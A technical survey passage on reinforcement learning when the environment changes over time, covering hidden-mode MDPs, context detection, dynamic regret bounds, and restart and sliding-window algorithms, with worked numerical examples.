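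The model has eight components, (Q, S, A, X, Y, R, Π, Ψ):

- Q is the set of modes.
- S and A are the states and actions, which all modes share.
- X is the mode-transition matrix: X(m, n) is the chance that mode m gives way to mode n at the next step.
- Y gives the transition probabilities within each mode: Y_m(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′ while mode m is in force.
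- R gives the rewards, with a separate average for each mode, state and action.
- Π and Ψ give the probabilities of the starting mode and the starting state.

Choi and colleagues expected far fewer modes than states and expected the mode to change rarely, though the model requires neither. The usual approach at the time was to let the agent keep learning and hope it could keep up with slow changes. Such an agent has no memory of old environments, so it has to relearn an environment that returns.

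A hidden-mode MDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP. Its state is the pair (m, s) of mode and environment state, and the agent observes only s. When the agent takes action a, the probability of moving from (m, s) to (n, s′) is X(m, n) · Y_m(s, a, s′).

With M modes, N states and K actions, the hidden-mode MDP has N²MK + M² transition parameters, and the equivalent partially observable model has M²N²K. Choi and colleagues tested a traffic problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, where the counts are 393 and 1,152. They call the first count "much less" than the second, but the second can never be more than M times the first, so with three modes the hidden-mode form saves at most two thirds of the parameters, however many states there are.

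### Updating a belief about the mode

The agent keeps a belief b(m), its probability that mode m is in force. After it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the new belief is

b′(n) ∝ Σₘ b(m) · Y_m(s, a, s′) · X(m, n)

where ∝ means that we then rescale the beliefs to add up to 1. The formula first raises the belief in modes that made the observed transition likely, and then allows for the chance that the mode has just changed.

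Choi and colleagues infer the mode from state transitions alone, so their learning algorithm as published could not tell M1 from M2, which each have only one state and always return to it. Only the rewards distinguish the two, so the formula needs another factor, the probability of the observed reward in mode m.

Suppose that the mode switches between M1 and M2 with probability 0.05 after each step, and that the good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. An agent that was certain of M1 on the last step now gives M1 a probability of 0.95. It goes left and unexpectedly receives 0.

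M1: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095
M2: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

Dividing by the sum, 0.14, gives a belief of 0.68 that the mode was M1 during the step just taken, and 0.32 that it was the other mode. The mode may have switched since, so the belief in M1 for the next step is 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.66. The agent should go left again, because bad luck is still more likely than a switch. If it gets a second 0, its belief in M1 falls to 0.21 and it should go right.

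If the rewards are not noisy, each one reveals the mode on that step. An agent that assumes the mode will stay the same for the next step is right with probability 1 − x, where x is the chance of a switch, so its return is 10(1 − x). This is 9.5 for x = 0.05. For x = 0.5 it is 5, as in the earlier case of a coin toss before every step. But for x = 1 the two modes alternate, and an agent that knows X can predict every switch and get the full 10. The agent can therefore do well even when changes are frequent, as long as they are predictable.

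### Learning the modes from data

The agent usually does not know X and Y. Choi and colleagues estimate them with a variant of the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. The algorithm starts with a guess at the model and uses the whole record, before and after each step, to calculate how likely each mode was at that step. It then re-estimates X and Y by counting the transitions in each mode, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

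In the traffic problem, cars from two directions share one lane, and the controller decides which side may go. The eight states record whether cars are waiting on each side and which side had the stop signal. In the first mode, the probabilities of waiting cars are 0.3 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The second mode reverses these probabilities, and the third sets both to 0.3.

Choi and colleagues ran the hidden-mode and general versions of the algorithm 20 times on records of up to about 5,000 steps. Both did badly with little data. As the records grew, the hidden-mode version improved much faster, and it took much less computing time. It could learn models with several hundred states and a few modes, which the general version couldn't do in a reasonable time.

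The saving in parameters is too small to explain this. The general algorithm takes time proportional to M²N² per step of data because it considers every pair of hidden states. With 3 modes and 300 states, that is 810,000 pairs. In the hidden-mode version, the agent observes the states before and after each transition, so the algorithm sums over only the 9 pairs of modes.

Finding a good policy is a separate problem. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001) addressed it in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* with a version of value iteration that splits the value function into components. This method used several orders of magnitude less time and memory than solving the equivalent partially observable MDP.

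The 1999 model still required the designer to set the number of modes in advance. Its agent learned from a record it was given, and the model included no method for exploring.

### Several models weighted by their predictions

Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that learns and acts at the same time. It consists of several modules, each with its own model of the transitions, its own model of the rewards and its own value function. After every step, each module gets a "responsibility" between 0 and 1 according to how well it predicted the new state:

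λᵢ(t) ∝ λᵢ(t − 1)^α · Fᵢ(s′ | s, a)

Fᵢ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that module i gave to the state that followed. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the previous responsibilities count. With α = 0.8, responsibilities of 0.95 and 0.05 shrink towards each other, to 0.91 and 0.09, before the update uses the new evidence. If the first module gave the new state a probability of 0.1 and the second gave it 0.9, the responsibilities become 0.54 and 0.46. This is close to the hidden-mode belief update, but the exponent replaces the matrix X, so the agent can forget an old mode but can't learn which mode usually follows it.

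The responsibilities also control learning. Each module updates its models and values using its prediction errors multiplied by λᵢ, so a module with a responsibility near zero hardly changes and largely retains what it learned in other environments. To choose an action, the agent sums the modules' estimates of each action's value, weighted by λᵢ.

In the first test, a hunter chases prey on a 7 × 7 grid whose edges wrap around. Each prey moves in one of four diagonal directions, drawn at random at the start of the chase. The reward is 10 for a catch and −1 for each step. An agent with four modules came close to the minimum average number of steps, and each module specialised in one direction. A single Q-learner did clearly worse.

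So did a modular Q-learner that assigned responsibility by errors in predicted value rather than in predicted state. Doya and colleagues suggest that different prey have almost the same value when they are far away, whereas their direction of movement is easy to see at any distance. The advantage depends on the task, however, because their agent would not detect a change that affected only rewards, such as a switch from M1 to M2, which would show up as errors in value.

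The second test was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Four modules first trained for 50 trials on a pendulum of mass 1 and length 1. The task then switched between this pendulum and one of mass 0.2 and length 10. At first the agent failed with the new pendulum and got worse with the old one, because modules that had shared the old task were now adapting to both. After about 80 trials, the modules began to specialise and the agent could swing up either pendulum.

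A module in this system need not correspond to a mode. Even when the pendulum never changed, some modules specialised in the region near the bottom and others in the region near the top. The designer again chooses the number of modules. In this fixed task, learning was fastest with two modules and more erratic with eight.

### A new model when none fits

da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, removed the need to choose the number in advance. Their method, RL-CD, stores a model of transitions and rewards for each environment, or "context", that the agent has met, along with a policy for it. Each model has a quality score E, which RL-CD revises after every step:

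e = c · (Ω · e_R + (1 − Ω) · e_T)

E ← E + ρ · (e − E)

Here e_R and e_T measure how well the model predicted the latest reward and transition, from 1 for a perfect prediction down to −1. Ω sets how much the rewards count relative to the transitions. The confidence factor c is small if the model has little experience of that state and action. The rate ρ determines how quickly older measurements lose influence. The agent acts on the model with the highest score. If that score falls below a threshold, RL-CD creates a new model and starts learning it.

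In this example, an agent has a perfect model of M1, with a score of 1, when M2 begins. Ω is 1 because M1 and M2 differ only in their rewards, ρ is 0.2, the threshold is 0 and confidence is full. The agent keeps going left and getting 0, and the model's grade is −1 each time. Its score falls to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, so the agent starts a new model after four bad steps. These figures ignore the small corrections the agent makes to the old model in the meantime. If M1 later returns, the old model's score recovers and the agent can reuse its old policy immediately.

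A larger ρ would shorten the delay but let a few atypical rewards in a noisy environment trigger a false alarm. RL-CD has no guarantee on how much reward the agent loses as a result, unlike later detection methods, which have proven regret bounds.

Da Silva and colleagues tested RL-CD in a simple changing environment and in a noisy one. RL-CD did better than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and had some advantages over methods designed for changing environments.

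RL-CD reacts to changes but doesn't anticipate them, because it has no equivalent of the matrix X. If M1 and M2 alternated at every step, RL-CD could settle on a single model in which both actions have an average reward of 0.5, and its return would be about 5, compared with 10 for the hidden-mode agent given X.

### Whether hidden and changing environments are the same

Hidden modes can be reduced to a partially observable MDP, which raises the question of whether every changing environment is a fixed one that the agent can't fully see. Khetarpal and colleagues treat change and partial observability as two complementary views of one problem. They suggest that people experience change mostly because they live in a huge world among others who alter their behaviour for reasons that may be unknown. Similarly, an agent playing against opponents who are still learning sees its rewards change, but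 a description that included the opponents' policies and learning rules would be fixed.

They state the equivalence as a formal proposition in two directions. The first direction is correct. It turns any MDP whose transitions and rewards change into a fixed partially observable MDP by adding the time to the state, as in the earlier construction, except that the agent doesn't observe the time.

Conversely, Khetarpal and colleagues claim that any partially observable MDP is a changing MDP, because the observation and the time together always identify the state. The hidden coin toss before the first step is a counterexample. M1 and M2 share a single state, so at step 1,000 the agent's observation and the time are the same under both and don't reveal which one it is in.

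If we write the environment as an MDP indexed by time, the expected reward for each action must be 0.5 at every step, the average over the coin. Every policy then has an expected return of 5. But a policy that tries left once and then keeps choosing the rewarded action has an expected return of 9.5 in the real environment, so the time-indexed MDP is not equivalent to the real environment.

We can repair the claim for hidden modes because the agent's actions don't affect them. We can therefore treat the whole sequence of modes as drawn at random before the agent starts. The partially observable MDP is then a probability distribution over changing MDPs, one for each possible sequence of modes.

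Even the lottery fails if the hidden state responds to the agent's actions. Suppose the environment starts as M1 and permanently becomes M2 the first time the agent goes right. At step 10, going left gives a reward of 1 to an agent that has always gone left and 0 to one that has gone right before, although both have the same observation. A list of MDPs indexed only by time therefore can't describe this environment.

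The error matters for the design of agents. With the hidden coin toss, the agent needs to remember its first reward as well as know the observation and the time. If the proposition held in both directions, a policy that depended only on the observation and the time would always be good enough.

### What the hidden-mode models assume

Hidden-mode models are useful when the same few environments keep returning. If the reward for left in M1 falls by 0.01 per step until it reaches zero, the environment passes through about a hundred static MDPs, once each. A model with a mode for each could never reuse one. Lecarpentier and Rachelson group the work of Choi, Doya and da Silva together as research on abrupt change, and replace the list of modes with a limit on the speed of change. Later deep reinforcement learning agents kept the hidden variable but let it vary continuously.

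Choi and colleagues also assume that the chance of leaving a mode is the same at every step. With a switching probability of 0.05, a mode lasts 20 steps on average, but one that has already lasted 100 steps is no more likely to end than a new one. This describes rush hour poorly, since it ends at roughly the same time each day. *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng, 2014) extends the model so that the time spent in a mode can follow other distributions.

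The model also assumes, as a simplification, that the agent's actions do not affect the mode. Choi and colleagues note that actions might affect it in some applications, in which case an MDP should govern the mode changes instead of the matrix X. A recommender system that alters its users' tastes would need this version.

All the modes share the same states and actions. When a shop adds a product, the stored models may still predict everything else correctly, so an agent that monitors prediction errors can miss the change, as can one that monitors only its rewards.

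## Guarantees when change is limited, 2002 to 2026

From 2002 onwards, theorists proved guarantees on the agent's reward that hold even if no old environment comes back. They assumed that the environment stays close to a reference MDP, jumps only a limited number of times, or keeps its total change within a budget.

### Staying close to a reference model

*ε-MDPs* (Szita, Takács and Lörincz, 2002) allows the transition probabilities to change arbitrarily at each step, as long as they stay within a distance ε of those in a fixed reference MDP. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. For example, if a robot slips with probability 0.15 in the reference model and the real probability varies between 0.1 and 0.2, the probabilities of slipping and not slipping can each be off by up to 0.05, so ε is 0.1.

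An algorithm that converges to the optimal values in a fixed MDP provably also ends up close to them in an ε-MDP, with an error proportional to ε. Q-learning can therefore find a near-optimal policy in an ε-MDP without any special provision for change.

The environment can change at every step forever, but it must stay close to a fixed MDP. A car whose tyres wear down permanently will eventually break this condition. Szita and colleagues partly get around this with event-learning, in which the agent chooses the next state it wants and a separate controller works out how to get there. If a motor suddenly weakens, the controller can push harder so that the desired state still follows with nearly the same probability. A large change in the machine then causes only a small change in the MDP that the agent has to learn.

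### Jumps, budgets and dynamic regret

Later work mostly drops the reference model and limits either the number of jumps, L, or the total change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use two variation budgets, one for rewards and one for transitions:

B_r = Σₜ max |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|

B_p = Σₜ max ‖p_{t+1}(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁

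Each maximum is over all states and actions, and Szita and colleagues use the second distance. At every step, the largest change anywhere in the MDP counts against the budget.

A jump from M1 to M2 uses 1 unit of the budget, since the reward for each action changes by 1. If the reward for left instead falls by 0.01 a step until it reaches zero, that also uses 1 unit, but over 100 changes rather than one. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's Lipschitz bound limits the speed of change rather than the total.

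The usual measure of success is dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy for the environment at each moment. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for its whole life. Suppose M1 lasts for 500 steps and then M2 for another 500. "Always left", "always right" and tossing a coin all earn 500 on average, so the coin-tosser has a static regret of 0 and a dynamic regret of 500. An agent that takes four bad steps before noticing the switch earns 996, so its dynamic regret is 4 and its static regret is −496.

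Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, point out that the best single policy in hindsight may be an unrealistic benchmark for a robot or a network whose surroundings change. Dynamic regret can also be a poor benchmark, since no agent can avoid it in the earlier example where a hidden coin is tossed before every step.

The best policy can even earn more than the benchmark, which Cheung and colleagues define as the sum, over all steps, of the best long-run average reward in each step's static MDP. Suppose walking from one room to another gives a reward of 1 on odd steps only, and walking back gives 1 on even steps only. In either static MDP, an agent can average at most 0.5, by walking back and forth. In the real environment, the same walk earns 1 at every step. Cheung and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best policy can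 exceed their benchmark, which grows with the square root of the budget times the number of steps. In this example the budget grows by 1 per step, so the limit is too loose to be useful, but it is tight when change is slow.

### Why changing rewards are easier than changing transitions

In 2009, Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues studied MDPs whose rewards can change arbitrarily from one step to the next while the transitions stay fixed and known. An agent can achieve low static regret in this setting without a budget on the changes. Later researchers extended this result to unknown transitions and to agents that see only the rewards they receive, with regret that still grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

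This works because a policy visits a given state equally often in every episode, even if the rewards change. Its total reward therefore depends only on how often it takes each action in each state and on the average reward for doing so. The agent can estimate both from experience.

If the transitions change, an agent that plans with the average model can choose badly. Suppose a corridor has two doors in a row, with a reward of 1 behind the second. In odd episodes only the first door opens, and in even episodes only the second does, so no agent gets through both. In the average model, each door opens half the time, so an agent gets through both with probability 1/4. If staying outside gives a reward of 0.2, an agent that plans with the average model enters the corridor and earns nothing. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, identify this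 mismatch between the average model and the actual episodes as the source of the penalty for changing transitions in earlier regret bounds.

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) contains the first regret bounds for arbitrary changes in both rewards and transitions. The bounds assume that the agent sees the full reward and transition functions after acting. Even with this information, achieving low regret is computationally hard, according to *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023).

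Learning is harder for an agent that sees only its own experience. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) gives an example that works like a combination lock. Each episode has H steps with two actions per step, and one secret sequence of actions gives slightly more reward than the others. The environment scrambles the states at random in every episode, so the states the agent sees don't reveal whether its actions so far match the secret sequence. It has to treat each of the 2^H sequences as a separate option. Over K episodes, the regret is at least proportional to √(2^H · K), or to K if that is smaller. With 20 steps there are about a million sequences, so the agent needs roughly a million episodes before its average regret can start to fall. The bound holds even when regret is measured against a single fixed policy, because the secret sequence never changes.

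Wang and colleagues found the exact growth rate for a stronger benchmark, the best fixed policy that can use the history of the current episode. Remembering the history doesn't help in a fixed MDP, but it can help in a changing one, because the agent may be able to tell from an early state which rules are in force. In their example, two sets of rules alternate over five episodes. The best policy without memory has an average loss of 2/5, and one with memory has a loss of 0.

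Their algorithm estimates how likely each complete sequence of states and actions is under a candidate policy by reweighting the sequences the agent has experienced, without estimating the transitions. Its regret grows like √((SA)^H · K), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions available at each step, and they prove that no algorithm can do better apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, this bound is weaker than the trivial one, which assumes the agent loses all the available reward in every episode, until about 10^23 episodes. The regret per episode eventually goes to zero, but this takes a practical number of episodes only when episodes are very short.

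In most real systems, only a few points can change arbitrarily, such as one vulnerable router in a network. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) lets the transitions change arbitrarily at Λ steps of each episode and keeps them fixed at the others. Its algorithm records what happened at those Λ steps. Given those outcomes, the probabilities of everything else are the same in every episode, so the agent can learn them as usual.

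If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, the regret against policies with memory grows like H√(K · (SA)^(Λ+1)). With one vulnerable step in the example above, the bound becomes useful after about 400 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* gives a regret bound over K episodes that grows like √K plus the total change in transitions, and it holds for arbitrary rewards. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that if even one state changes drastically in every episode, the total change grows in proportion to K and the bound is no longer useful.

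### Forgetting at the right speed

For low dynamic regret, an agent has to discard old data. Under a sliding window it estimates everything from the last W steps. Suppose the environment drifts by v per step and rewards are between 0 and 1. The oldest data in the window are off by about vW, and the random error of an average over W samples is about 1/√W. The loss per step is then roughly

vW + 1/√W

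A longer window reduces the noise but includes more outdated data. The best length is W = (1/(2v))^(2/3). With a budget of 10 over a million steps, v is 0.00001 and the best window is about 1,360 steps. The loss per step is 0.0136 from drift and 0.0271 from noise, which adds up to about 40,700 over the agent's life. The total loss would be about 101,000 with a window of 100 steps and about 110,000 with one of 10,000.

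For a budget B and T steps, the smallest total loss is 1.89 · B^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and the B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) rate appears throughout the literature. If the budget is fixed, the loss per step tends to zero as T grows. But if the environment keeps drifting at a constant speed v, the budget is vT and the total loss is proportional to T. Our example agent would keep losing 0.04 per step indefinitely. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) make this point about gradual change in general in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* An agent can have sublinear dynamic regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, only if the drift slows fast enough. This condition is unrealistic for lifelong learning, where wear and changing tastes have no reason to stop.

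Restarting is a cruder way to forget. In 2010, Thomas Jaksch and colleagues published UCRL2, an algorithm for fixed MDPs, and showed that it could also handle a limited number of jumps if it periodically discarded all its data and restarted. Cheung and colleagues outline the usual analysis, which divides the agent's time into equal blocks. If the environment jumps L times, at most L blocks contain a jump, and the analysis counts all the reward in those blocks as lost. The environment is fixed within every other block, so the ordinary guarantee applies there.

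With ten jumps in a million steps and blocks of 1,360 steps, the agent loses about 13,600 steps in the blocks that contain jumps. It also loses about √1,360 ≈ 37 in each of about 740 blocks, or 27,100 in total. The sum is again 40,700, because the calculation is the same as for the window, with the number of jumps L in place of the budget. In 2018, Pratik Gajane and colleagues used a sliding window to handle jumps and obtained the same dependence on L and T.

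For jumps, this is far from the best possible. An agent that knew when the jumps were coming could restart at each one and lose about √100,000 ≈ 316 in each stretch of 100,000 steps, or roughly 3,200 altogether, which is the √(LT) rate. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that regular restarts, fixed windows and fixed discounting of old data all fail to reach this rate, even when the agent knows L.

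### A model that never existed

Windows work well when there is only one state. With several states, averaging creates a further problem, which Cheung and colleagues showed with a small example.

Suppose two rooms each have a red and a blue button. Under the first set of rules, blue takes the agent to the other room and red does nothing. Under the second, red moves the agent and blue does nothing. The rules swap every 100 steps, and the window is 400 steps.

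- In steps 1 to 100, the agent is in room 1 and presses red, which does nothing.
- At step 101 the rules have swapped, and red takes it to room 2. It presses blue there until step 200, and nothing happens.
- From step 201 the first rules are back. The agent now presses red in room 2, which does nothing until the rules swap again and step 301 returns it to room 1.
- It then presses blue in room 1 until step 400, and nothing happens.

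In each room, the agent has now pressed red 101 times and moved once, and pressed blue 99 times without moving. It estimates that the best way to cross is to press red, which would take 101 attempts on average. But at any given time, one of the two buttons would have worked immediately. The data for red and blue come mostly from different times, so together they describe an environment that never existed.

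The agent may therefore stop trying to reach the other room even if it offers much more reward. Ordinary optimism, as used in UCRL2 and similar algorithms, doesn't solve this. These algorithms keep a confidence region, the set of models plausible given the data, and follow the best policy for the most favourable model in it. But the region shrinks as the agent collects data. Cheung and colleagues prove that in this example, for a window of W steps, crossing between rooms takes at least about √(W / log W) steps in every model in the region.

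Their solution, confidence widening, adds a margin η to the region for the transitions. If the transitions have changed by less than η within the window, the widened region very probably contains the current model. The most favourable model is then at least as good as the real one, so the agent has no reason to give up on a room that is easy to reach. If the transitions have changed by more than η, as in the example, the region may still miss the current model. But each such failure uses at least η of the budget, so there can be only about B_p/η of them, and the analysis treats those periods as lost.

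The full algorithm, with the unwieldy name SWUCRL2-CW, has a dynamic regret of at most

D · (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

apart from constants and logarithms. D is the largest diameter of any static MDP in the sequence, where the diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to get between. The widening is responsible for the worse exponents, 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 1/3 and 2/3. A large η makes the agent too optimistic at every step, and a small one makes failures more common. With a single state there are no transitions to estimate, and the algorithm achieves the better rate.

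The designer has to know the budgets to choose W and η. A second algorithm, BORL, has the same regret bound but does not require the budgets to be known. It divides the agent's life into blocks and tries a different combination of W and η in each. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, which has one state and several actions, and uses the total reward from each block as the bandit's reward.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, avoided the misleading model by not estimating transitions at all. Their RestartQ-UCB is a version of Q-learning that forgets everything at regular intervals and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. A further bonus covers the change expected within each interval. For tasks with H steps per episode and a total budget B, its regret grows like

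S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · B^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3)

In their simulations it earned rewards competitive with those of a leading alternative and used 0.18% of the computing time.

### Detecting change without knowing the budget

Wei and Luo's MASTER was meant to remove the need for prior knowledge without the drawback of BORL. It runs many copies of an algorithm for fixed environments, with random starting times and durations of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. At each step it follows the scheduled copy with the shortest duration and pauses the others. The short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and the long ones to detect small changes, which takes more data.

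After each step, MASTER tests whether a copy earned much more than the current estimate of what is possible, which would mean that the environment has improved, and whether recent rewards have fallen well short of the estimates. It restarts if either is true. For bandits and episodic MDPs, Wei and Luo derived a dynamic regret bound of √(LT) or B^(1/3) · T^(2/3), whichever is smaller. The agent doesn't need to know L or B, but in a task without episodes, it needs to know the largest diameter.

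The 2024 paper by Gerogiannis and colleagues examined the constants hidden in this result. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so the averages that the tests compare can differ by at most 1. But in a life of a million steps, the alarm thresholds are at least 15.6 for the first test and 5.2 for the second. Both tests can give an alarm only if the agent lives for at least 1.24 billion steps. In shorter lives, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. The regret bound is larger than T, and so gives no information, for any life of up to about 4 × 10^14 steps.

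In April 2026 the same researchers reported a more basic problem, an error in the proof (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026, *DARLING*). Wei and Luo's argument uses the probability that a copy of a given length starts at a given time, on the condition that MASTER has not yet restarted. But whether it has restarted depends on which copies have already run, so the condition changes the probability. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the proof can be easily repaired and think the bound could be invalid unless somebody finds a completely different proof. The guarantee for MDPs is therefore in doubt, though nobody has shown that the rate is unachievable.

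### How much regret is unavoidable

Mao and colleagues proved the first lower bound for MDPs with a variation budget. For episodic tasks, every algorithm has a regret of at least about

S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · B^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

in some environment. RestartQ-UCB therefore has the best possible dependence on everything except the episode length, where it is worse by a factor of H^(1/3).

A simple case shows where the rate comes from. A life of a million steps could be divided into about 460 stretches of 2,150 steps. In each stretch, one of two actions, chosen at random, is better by only 0.02. If rewards are noisy, an agent needs roughly 1/0.02², or about 2,500, samples to detect this gap, which is more than a stretch contains. It therefore picks the worse action about half the time and loses about 21.5 per stretch, or some 9,900 in total. All the changes together use a budget of less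 than 10.

Gerogiannis and colleagues proved the first lower bound for piecewise-stationary MDPs. With N jumps over K episodes, the regret is at least proportional to

√(S · A · H³ · N · K)

In one construction, the agent moves through a tree of choices and ends in either a good state or a bad one. One choice at the end of the tree gives a slightly better chance of reaching the good state. After each jump, the best choice may become whichever one the agent is expected to try least.

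They needed a separate proof because neither kind of limit includes the other. An environment with ten jumps may exceed a budget of 1, and one with a budget of 1 may change at every step. The drift example above has about 460 jumps, so it doesn't apply to an environment with only ten. Ten jumps in rewards between 0 and 1 use a budget of at most 10, so a lower bound for ten jumps does apply to that budget, but it gives a loss of only about 3,200, roughly a third of the 9,900 in the drift example.

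### Restarting when the environment changes

DARLING, the algorithm in the 2026 paper, also restarts a standard learning algorithm when it detects a change, but it looks for changes in the MDP itself. Every so often it runs a probing episode with random actions. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps one record of the rewards and one for each possible next state. If a statistical test finds a shift in the average of any record, DARLING discards everything and restarts.

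Probing matters because a good agent rarely tries actions it considers bad. If the reward for going right in M1 rises from 0 to 2, an agent that always goes left will never find out. DARLING uses the probes only to detect changes, so they don't affect what the main algorithm learns.

With a suitable base algorithm, DARLING matches the regret lower bound up to logarithmic factors without needing the number of jumps in advance. The proof assumes that the jumps are far enough apart for the agent to collect the samples it needs, and that a policy acting at random has a reasonable chance of reaching every state at every step. The second assumption fails in the combination lock, where random actions complete a 20-step sequence about once in a million episodes.

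Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten benchmarks over 50,000 episodes, with the average number of jumps reaching as high as 659. It collected more reward than every competing method, including MASTER, in all the piecewise-stationary tests, and it also did well under drift. Almost all the tests violated the conditions of the proof.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from detecting changes. The probing rate follows the formula in the paper's theorem. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that formula gives one probing episode in about 2,600 before the first restart. A run of 50,000 episodes would have about 20 probes, or 200 samples for 400 combinations of state, action and step. With so few samples, the tests could hardly detect anything, and the advantage may come mostly from the more recent base algorithm.

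DARLING also discards everything it has learned at each restart, so it has no advantage when an old environment returns. RL-CD and the hidden-mode models could reuse what they had learned.

### Policy gradients in an unbroken life

The algorithms described so far choose actions by estimating values or models. Many practical systems instead adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction increases the reward. Jali and colleagues proved the first dynamic regret bound for a method of this kind in a single continuing run with undiscounted rewards. In their algorithm, NS-NAC, a critic estimates the value of each action under the current policy, and an actor gradually shifts probability towards the actions with higher values. NS-NAC restarts periodically and learns faster when the budget for change is larger.

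For a budget of 10 over a million steps, their formulas give 68 restarts, a learning rate of about 0.02 for the critic and one of about 0.003 for the actor. The regret is at most about

S^(1/2) · A^(1/2) · B^(1/6) · T^(5/6)

A second version, which tunes itself as BORL does, has the same bound without needing the budget as an input. The proof assumes that the agent's distribution over states settles quickly under every policy and in every environment, which excludes environments where, for example, a door can lock permanently.

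The table compares these rates for a limit of 10 and a million steps. It leaves out constants, logarithms and all factors that depend on the size of the MDP.

| Method | Limit on change | Rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular restarts or a sliding window | L jumps | L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Restarted Q-learning | budget B | B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Sliding window with widened regions | budget B | B^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 56,200 |
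| Actor-critic with restarts | budget B | B^(1/6) · T^(5/6) | 146,800 |
| Lower bound | L jumps | L^(1/2) · T^(1/2) | 3,200 |
| Lower bound | budget B | B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 21,500 |

The actor-critic bound is almost seven times the lower bound. Jali and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from their proof rather than the algorithm. Their analysis of the actor needs a bound on the critic's error, but the available guarantee bounds the squared error, and the conversion loses precision. The same mismatch affects the best known results for actor-critic methods in fixed MDPs. Their simulations support this explanation, since NS-NAC performed about as well as three algorithms with better bounds, but the simulations covered only one small family of artificial environments.

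### What the bounds leave out

All these results assume that the sets of states and actions stay the same. The variation budget compares the reward for an action at one step with the reward for the same action at the next, which is meaningless if the action is new. A designer who knew every future action could list them all in advance and give each a reward of 0 until it becomes available. Its arrival would then be an ordinary change in rewards, but the regret grows with the length of the list.

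Most of the bounds also assume that the sequence of environments doesn't depend on what the agent does, so they don't cover a recommender system that changes its users' tastes. The bounds for a single run without resets require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as entering a room whose door locks. The bounds also don't count the computing time needed to find a new solution after each change.

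Every bound for general MDPs depends on the numbers of states and actions. Such bounds are reasonable for the two-room example but useless for a robot with a camera, which will almost never see exactly the same image twice. DARLING would need an unmanageable number of records there, one for every combination of state, action, step and next state.

Some results replace the number of states with the number of features, d, by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. DARLING has a version for this case whose regret grows like d√(H³NK). The features must be chosen in advance and remain adequate however the environment changes. None of the regret bounds above applies to large neural networks, which learn their own features from data and keep changing them during training.

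## Agents that predict or infer the coming environment, 2019 to 2026

The algorithms with regret bounds mostly react to change by discarding old data or restarting. That can be too late when an action has lasting consequences, as in the earlier example of two rooms whose doors lock. Even an agent that knows the current static MDP exactly needs some idea of the ones that follow, because its return depends on them. Since 2019, researchers have tried three main approaches. The agent can plan for the worst possible change, extrapolate from how policies have performed so far, or infer a hidden quantity that drives the change and learn how it evolves.

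### Planning for the worst

The agent in Lecarpentier and Rachelson's work receives the present static MDP at every step. It knows nothing about later ones except two limits on how fast they can change:

W₁(p_t(· | s, a), p_u(· | s, a)) ≤ L_p · |t − u|

|r_t(s, a, s′) − r_u(s, a, s′)| ≤ L_r · |t − u|

Here t and u are any two time steps and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. Per step, L_p limits how much the transitions can change, and L_r limits how much the reward for each particular outcome can change. The expected reward for an action also changes when outcomes become more or less likely, so Lecarpentier and Rachelson limit its change to L_R = L_p + L_r per step.

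This sum can be too small. Suppose one cell gives a reward of 1 and the next cell gives −1. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the first to the second changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 but lowers the expected reward by 0.2. The sum is correct only if the rewards for two outcomes never differ by more than the distance between them.

For a moment k steps ahead, the agent treats as possible every static MDP whose transitions are within k · L_p of the present ones and whose expected rewards are within k · L_R. Comparing each future MDP with the present one, rather than with its predecessor, simplifies the search. It also admits some sequences that change faster than the limits permit, which can only make the agent more cautious. With a limit of 0.01, for example, the reward for left in M1 could be 1.1 ten steps from now and 0.89 one step later.

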